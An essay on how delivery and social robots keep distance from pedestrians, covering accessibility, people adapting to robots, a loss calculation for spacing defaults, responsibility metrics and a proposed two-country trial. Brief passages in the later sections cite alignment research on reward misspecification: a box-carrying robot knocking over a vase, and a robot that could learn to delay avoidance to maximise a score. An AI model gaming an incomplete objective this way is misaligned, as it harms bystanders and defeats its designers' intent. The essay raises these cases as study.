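Many of the signals that make robots easier to pass, such as an early lane change or a light, are useless to a blind pedestrian. If a quiet robot stops to let her by, it becomes an obstacle that her cane may not touch until she is a step away. Under proposed principles described by Cities Today, robots would be visible or audible to everyone on the pavement. This requires both sound and visual signals, because a deaf pedestrian won't hear the sound that warns a blind one. The World Economic Forum suggests phone alerts, soft chirps like those at pedestrian crossings, and perhaps vibration. Phone alerts would reach only people who had installed an app, so they can't replace a sound from the robot itself.

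A hip-high robot is at face height for a small child, and children also behave differently from adults. Brown and colleagues cite early observations in which children discovered they could play with a robot's sensors. A child who runs up to a robot to make it stop may be comfortable at 10 cm, but the robot still needs to keep a greater distance to allow for what the child might do next.

One response is to have the robot recognise who is approaching and adjust. Care robots can do this with residents they know, but a pavement robot would have to guess a stranger's disability from appearance, and many disabilities don't show. A robot can avoid guessing by always leaving a gap wide enough for a wheelchair, making a quiet sound when it moves and slowing down near everyone. This causes some delay on trips where nobody needed the extra care.

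### When people adapt to robots

People are already changing how they walk around robots. In Tallinn, passers-by helped delivery robots stuck in snow, and researchers cited by Brown and colleagues suggest that the robots' cuteness encouraged this. When a robot with bright headlights came towards Robertson's family in Chicago, they "instinctively got out of its way", although a duty to yield would require the robot to give way to them.

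Stepping aside for a robot shows that the norm has changed only if people also think it rude not to. Robertson moved but resented it, and started a petition, with the slogan that pavements are for people, to try to enforce the existing norm.

Robot makers could unintentionally leave pedestrians to do most of the moving aside. CBS News reports that Coco is using a large and growing collection of video to develop a model for autonomous navigation. Suppose a robot and a walker need to move apart by 120 cm in total, and each moves 60 cm. If the company then has the robot move only 40 cm to save time, the walker has to move 80 cm to keep the same gap. The new recordings show people moving 80 cm, so a model trained on them will predict that people move that far. After a few rounds of cutting the robot's share and retraining, robots could be driving straight ahead while everyone else goes round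 them.

The adaptation could also be harmless. People may learn that a certain robot always keeps to one side, and stop worrying about it. Familiarity may also make a smaller gap comfortable, as it did in the earlier work where people stood closer to a robot they had met before. A city could tell these cases apart by filming the same pavement every year and measuring how far the robots and the pedestrians each move. It would also need to track who uses the pavement, because if wheelchair users start taking another street, it will look from both the recordings and the complaints as if everyone has got used to the robots.

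## Spacing as a test of how to specify unwritten norms

Cities and standards bodies mostly haven't set how far a robot should stay from people, so whoever installs the robot has to choose the distance. A short calculation can compare three ways to choose it (a fixed default, local calibration and learning from demonstration) in the simplest case, where a robot stops to talk to a stranger.

### What the wrong distance costs

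Suppose that people's preferred distances follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and that a robot stops x centimetres from everyone. Each centimetre too close for someone costs a, and each centimetre too far costs b. Stopping one centimetre farther back saves a for every person who still wanted more room, and costs b for every person who already had enough. If F(x) is the share of people who want x or less, the two balance when

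a · (1 − F(x)) = b · F(x)

which gives

F(x) = a / (a + b)

When too close is three times as bad as too far, this share is three-quarters, the rule that put the airport robot at 122 cm. That distance still won't suit everyone, and the average loss is

(a + b) · φ(z) · s

Here z is the number of standard deviations between the best distance and the average preference, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. With a = 3 and b = 1, z is 0.67 and the loss is 1.27 × s. The average preference does not appear in the formula, so once the robot stops at the best distance, the loss depends only on how much preferences vary among the people it treats alike.

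A separate setting for each country removes the differences between countries from the spread s. If preferences vary by 40 cm within countries and 15 cm between them, the worldwide spread is √(40² + 15²) ≈ 42.7 cm. Country settings reduce it to 40 cm, which cuts the loss by 6%. With the 42-country survey's estimates of 28.7 cm within Croatia and about 14 cm between countries, the cut is 10%. The table uses the survey estimates, and one unit of loss is one centimetre too far for one person.

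| How the robot sets its distance | Remaining spread | Average loss | Compared with the fixed default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single distance for the whole world | 32 cm | 41 | baseline |
| Average distance copied from local recordings | 29 cm | 46 | 13% more |
| Best distance for each country | 29 cm | 36 | 10% less |
| Adjusted after one clear reaction | 17 cm | 22 | 47% less |
| Adjusted after three clear reactions | 11 cm | 14 | 66% less |

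The last two rows assume that a person's reactions typically miss their true preference by 20 cm and that the robot doesn't know which country it is in.

Learning from demonstration performs worst, even with perfect recordings from the right country. A policy that copies the average distance is too close for half of the people it meets, because the average ignores which error is worse. A designer can fix this by adding two-thirds of a standard deviation to the learned distance, which reduces the loss to 36. Drivers who deliberately leave extra room would have a similar effect. For a single distance, learning can match a good country setting but has no obvious way to beat it.

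Other data give similar results. In *Childhood maltreatment is linked to larger preferred interpersonal distances*, Haim-Nachum, Sopp and colleagues (2024) gave 2,986 adults in many countries a reaction-time task with an approaching stranger and an approaching friend. Their statistical model estimates a variance of 0.34 between countries and 0.99 between people in the same country, with 0.20 unexplained. Based on these estimates, a setting for each country would cut the loss by 12%, and a setting for each person would cut it by 64%. The split between country and individual variance is rough because some countries seem to have contributed only one participant.

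In *Cultural and relational factors in interpersonal distance regulation* (Iandolo, López de la Nieta and colleagues, 2026), 305 students in Spain, Italy and Japan watched six figures, one of them a robot, approach on a laptop screen and stopped each one. Country accounts for about 10% of the variation in the students' average scores, so country settings would cut the loss by only 5%. Japanese students let the figures come closest and Spanish students kept them farthest, the opposite of what we would expect from Hall's division of cultures into contact and non-contact groups.

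The spread between individuals also appears in live encounters, so it isn't just the result of people marking a paper scale carelessly. In *Don't stand so close to me*, people kept an average of 80 cm from a live experimenter, with a standard deviation of 30 cm, almost the same as in Croatia.

Haim-Nachum and colleagues also found that people who had been abused or neglected as children wanted more distance from both friends and strangers. A robot can't see that history and shouldn't ask about it, but it can let people set the distance without giving a reason.

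### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats standing 60 cm too close as three times as bad as standing 20 cm too close, but it may be much worse than that. If discomfort grows with the square of the error in either direction, country settings reduce it by about 19% and using three reactions reduces it by about 88%. Country settings then look more worthwhile, and copying the local average becomes about 3% better than the fixed default instead of 13% worse.

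It also assumes that everyone reacts. If one person in five never reacts, as in the experiment with Robovie, and the robot keeps its default for them, the average loss after three approaches rises from 14 to 19, which is still less than half the loss from the fixed default. In a corridor, though, the robot approaches each person only once.

Preferences also change over time. Suppose the average rises from 100 cm to 154 cm, in line with the increase Croy and colleagues found during the pandemic. If the robot stays at 122 cm, its loss rises from 41 to about 108. Keeping the setting up to date would then matter far more than having a separate one for each country.

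The largest omission is the passing side. Suppose that half of a company's sites keep left, half keep right, and 90% of walkers at each site follow the local habit. A robot that keeps right everywhere gets blocked in half of its head-on encounters, while a robot set to the local habit gets blocked in a tenth. Local calibration therefore cuts blocked encounters by 80%. It cuts the corresponding loss for distance by only 10%, because people in the same place agree much less about distance than about which side to pass on.

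### Eight principles for judging a robot

A designer who wants to check these predictions needs a way to score a real robot, and distance is only part of it. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023), in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms*, define a socially navigating robot as one that reaches its goals while leaving the experience of those around it no worse, or even better. They break this down into eight principles:

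| Principle | What it asks of the robot |
|---|---|
| Safety | Don't harm people, other robots or the surroundings |
| Comfort | Don't annoy people or cause them stress |
| Legibility | Move so that others can tell where it is going |
| Politeness | Show consideration, in movement and in signals such as "excuse me" |
| Social competency | Follow local norms, such as which side to keep to |
| Understanding others | Predict what people will do and make allowance for it |
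| Proactivity | Take the initiative when everyone is waiting for someone else |
| Contextual appropriateness | Adjust all of these to the culture, place, person and task |

The first seven act as extra goals, and their weights depend on context. A robot rushing an emergency drug to a doctor can be less polite than usual, and a delivery robot should arguably keep farther from people than a guide robot does. Francis and colleagues give no numbers for these weights, so the designer has to fix, calibrate or learn them too. Researchers developed the list in discussions at a 2022 symposium, and pedestrians might have drawn up a different one.

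Personal space is mainly a matter of comfort. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how comfortable they were, or by recording how long the robot spent within a set distance of anyone. Ratings can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but they come only from people who agreed to answer. Distance violations are easy to count for everyone who passes. Neither method shows whether the robot or the person moved to keep them apart.

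### Who made room for whom

Probst, Wenzel and Dasi (2025), in *Responsibility and Engagement*, propose two measures of exactly that. They start by predicting how close two walkers' centres will come if both carry on at their present speed and direction. The conflict potential is

CP = max(0, 1 − predicted distance / (r₁ + r₂))

where r₁ and r₂ are the walkers' radii, which the team set at 0.5 m. It is 1 on a direct collision course and 0 if they will just miss each other. A weight that rises steadily from 0 to 1 over the last 12 seconds before the closest point turns this into the conflict at each moment.

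Suppose a robot and a walker are heading straight for each other, six seconds apart. The conflict is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the robot turns so that their centres will pass 60 cm apart, the conflict drops to 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the robot gets credit for removing 0.3. The robot's Responsibility is the share of the total conflict it removed during the encounter, and its Engagement is the share it added, for example by turning towards someone.

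In a simulated head-on meeting where the robot ignored a walker called Alice, she did all the avoiding and the robot's Responsibility was 0%. When they swapped roles, the robot's score was 100%. Measuring distance doesn't distinguish these encounters, because the gap is the same whoever moves aside.

The same thing happened in a simulated crowd of 20 people in a 10 m square. When a robot drove straight ahead without reacting to anyone, people took a median of about 99% of the Responsibility, and only about 1% of the conflict remained unresolved. The robot would have had few distance violations because everyone got out of its way. A robot that reacted only within 1 m took about 3% of the Responsibility, and one that used the social force model took about 33%.

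A robot can also do all the avoiding and still come too close. One robot that overtook Alice from behind scored 100% when the measure considered only collisions. When Probst and colleagues enlarged the radii to include personal space, its score fell to 64%. The rest of the conflict was never resolved, because Alice couldn't see the robot coming and so couldn't make more room.

The measures also respond to rudeness towards a group. Here a robot met Alice and Bob walking towards it, and took one of three routes:

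| Route | Responsibility towards Alice | Responsibility towards Bob | Engagement with Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around both, clear of Bob | 57% | no conflict | none |
| Around both on the other side | 49% | 61% | 20% |
| Between them | 41% | 25% | 56% |

The order matches the team's own view of which route was best, but no pedestrians gave an opinion, and all these encounters were simulations.

A high score doesn't guarantee good manners either. A robot that swerves to the wrong side can still get the full Responsibility score, because the formula ignores conventions about which side to pass on. The measure also undervalues early action, as Probst and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a robot and a walker each remove half of the conflict potential, the robot 4.7 seconds before they meet and the walker 0.7 seconds before. The time weights are 0.61 and 0.94, so the robot gets only 39% of their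 combined credit. A robot trained to maximise this score could learn to wait, although people in the Japanese hallway study preferred the robot that changed lanes early.

### Incomplete contracts

Any score that leaves something out can cause this kind of trouble, and economists had studied the problem in employment contracts long before it arose in robots. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the goal that a designer gives an AI system to a contract that can't cover every case. In its example, a robot carrying boxes across a room may knock over a vase in its way if its reward depends only on the boxes. A human worker would walk round the vase, although no employment contract mentions it, because law and custom fill the gaps with implied terms.

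One result about incentives is that when workers have several tasks and their employer pays generously for the one that is easy to measure, they neglect the others. A weaker incentive can therefore produce better work. A designer who heavily penalises every approach within 1.2 m may likewise get a robot that keeps its distance but blocks doorways.

They propose building systems that can supply the implied terms by predicting what a community would approve of or punish. Current models do this unevenly, judging by their low scores on *NormViz*, the test of local norms in pictures. A spacing norm is one of the easier implied terms to supply, because people react to a violation within seconds by glaring or stepping back.

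### Behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences

A system could instead try to infer what people want from their behavior. Several explanations can fit the same recordings of people walking in a single corridor, though wider corridors help to distinguish between them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) prove in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* that a deeper ambiguity remains no matter how many environments the observer sees.

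What someone does depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Suppose a man passes strangers at 60 cm even in a wide lobby. He may want 60 cm, or he may want 120 cm and misjudge distances. In principle, he could want the opposite of what he does and be consistently bad at getting it. Each of these pairs of goal and ability can fit his behaviour perfectly. Choosing the simplest pair doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd pairs are about as simple as the true one.

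An observer therefore can't tell from behaviour alone what counts as a mistake, and has to make assumptions. The main assumption needed for spacing is that someone who steps back wanted more room. This is plausible but not always true, since people also step back to let others through, and a robot can check it by asking. It is much harder to find such an assumption for someone who stays up all night gambling or signs a contract without reading it.

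### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether preferences are the right target for alignment. They argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the matter should negotiate those standards. The suggestion that a delivery robot should keep farther away than a guide is a small example of a role-specific standard.

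A rule that people may choose their own distance is itself a norm, and it applies only within bounds that other people accept. A passenger who wants 3 m of clear space can't have it in a crowded corridor, and a robot shouldn't keep farther from people of one nationality because its owner prefers it. Shared norms are therefore still needed, even though the loss calculation seems to favor individual preferences because most of the gain comes from adjusting to each person.

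The harder question is who negotiates. In Chicago, companies were already running robots on the pavements when residents petitioned for a hearing and clear rules. Leibo and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and Technological Progress as Sewing an Ever-Growing, Ever-Changing, Patchy, and Polychrome Quilt*, expect disagreement to last and propose managing it rather than resolving it. They want communities to adapt AI systems to their own norms, keep revising them, and share authority among several centres. For spacing, a city could set the speed limit, building managers could choose which side robots use, and each person could adjust the distance. The approach is weaker where a community's norm harms some of its own members, because someone must then decide whose objections count.

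### Where the comparison with spacing breaks down

Some lessons from spacing should apply to other unwritten norms. Before adding local settings, a designer can check whether people differ mainly between places or within them, and can choose a default based on which error would be worse. Records of behaviour need the same caution for other norms, because they reflect who was recorded and the limits on what those people could do.

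But most norms can't be expressed as a number the way distance can. If a care robot hears a resident say that she has stopped taking her medicine, some families would expect it to tell a nurse, while others would call that a betrayal. These expectations don't lie on a scale with an acceptable midpoint, and people disagree about whose wishes should decide what the robot does.

The robot would also be slow to learn what to tell the nurse. Someone who finds it too close steps back at once, whereas the resident may only find out weeks later that it repeated a confidence, and may then stop talking to it. Its mistakes would do more harm too, because three betrayed confidences or three missed warnings are worse than standing too close three times.

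High stakes also change the best default distance. If standing too close were 1,000 times as bad as standing too far away, the best default would be far enough for 99.9% of people, or about 2 m when the average preference is 1 m and the standard deviation is 32 cm. Hardly any survey includes enough people to estimate what one person in a thousand wants, and the bell curve is least reliable at its ends. A robot that kept 2 m away would also be useless in most corridors. When breaking a norm would do serious harm, it makes more sense to have the system ask first or leave the decision to a person than to keep refining a default.

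Spacing errors can injure people, as happened to the man in Chicago who needed stitches. A robot should therefore keep a fixed safety distance and learn people's preferences only beyond it.

### A trial in Germany and Singapore

Nobody appears to have compared the three ways of setting a spacing rule using the same robot in two countries. Germany and Singapore would suit this trial because people in the two countries tend to pass on opposite sides, and teams in both have already worked with robot dogs. Seven of the eight sites in Marpally and colleagues' collection are university campuses, so the trial should also include hospitals, offices and stations. The 42-country survey didn't cover Singapore, so a pilot would have to measure preferred distances there.

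Every site would use the same model of robot, with the same top speed and the same safety software, under three kinds of control:

- The fixed robot keeps right and uses one set of distances everywhere.
- The calibrated robot uses a side and distances that the team has measured at the site.
- The learned robot uses a policy trained on local people driving it at the site.

The team would spend equal time at each site on measuring and on driving. Each participant would meet all three robots in random order, without knowing which was which. The robot would pass them in a corridor at least 3 m wide, stop to talk to them, and navigate past a queue and a pair of people in conversation. After each stop to talk, the participant would have the robot move until the distance felt right. The loss would be the size of that correction, with each centimetre too close counted three times.

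Country settings should bring only a small gain, so the trial has to be large. If a country's average is 14 cm from the worldwide one, the trial needs about 280 people who each meet both robots to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain, or 20 people at each of 14 sites in each country. The team would also record blocked encounters and ratings of Responsibility and comfort. It would report wheelchair users' results separately so that the overall average doesn't obscure them.

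The fixed robot will almost certainly block more people in Singapore than the others do, which would count against a fixed side but not against a fixed distance. The results that would count against each approach are more specific:

| Approach | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Fixed distance | The calibrated robot's loss is at least 10% lower in both countries |
| Country setting | Distances measured at one Singapore site work no better at another than German distances do |
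| Adjusting to the person | After three corrections, the loss has fallen by less than a third |
| Learning from demonstration | The learned robot cuts through queues and conversations as often as the calibrated one, or leaves more of the avoiding to people |

The test of adjustment to the individual would have the calibrated robot approach each participant three more times and use their corrections. Based on the calculation, the loss should fall by about two-thirds. A much smaller fall would suggest that people's wishes change from minute to minute, or that people are too polite to correct a robot.

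Finally, the team would mirror each country's learned policy left to right and test it in the other country, to see whether a company could train its robots in one country and change only the passing side for the other.
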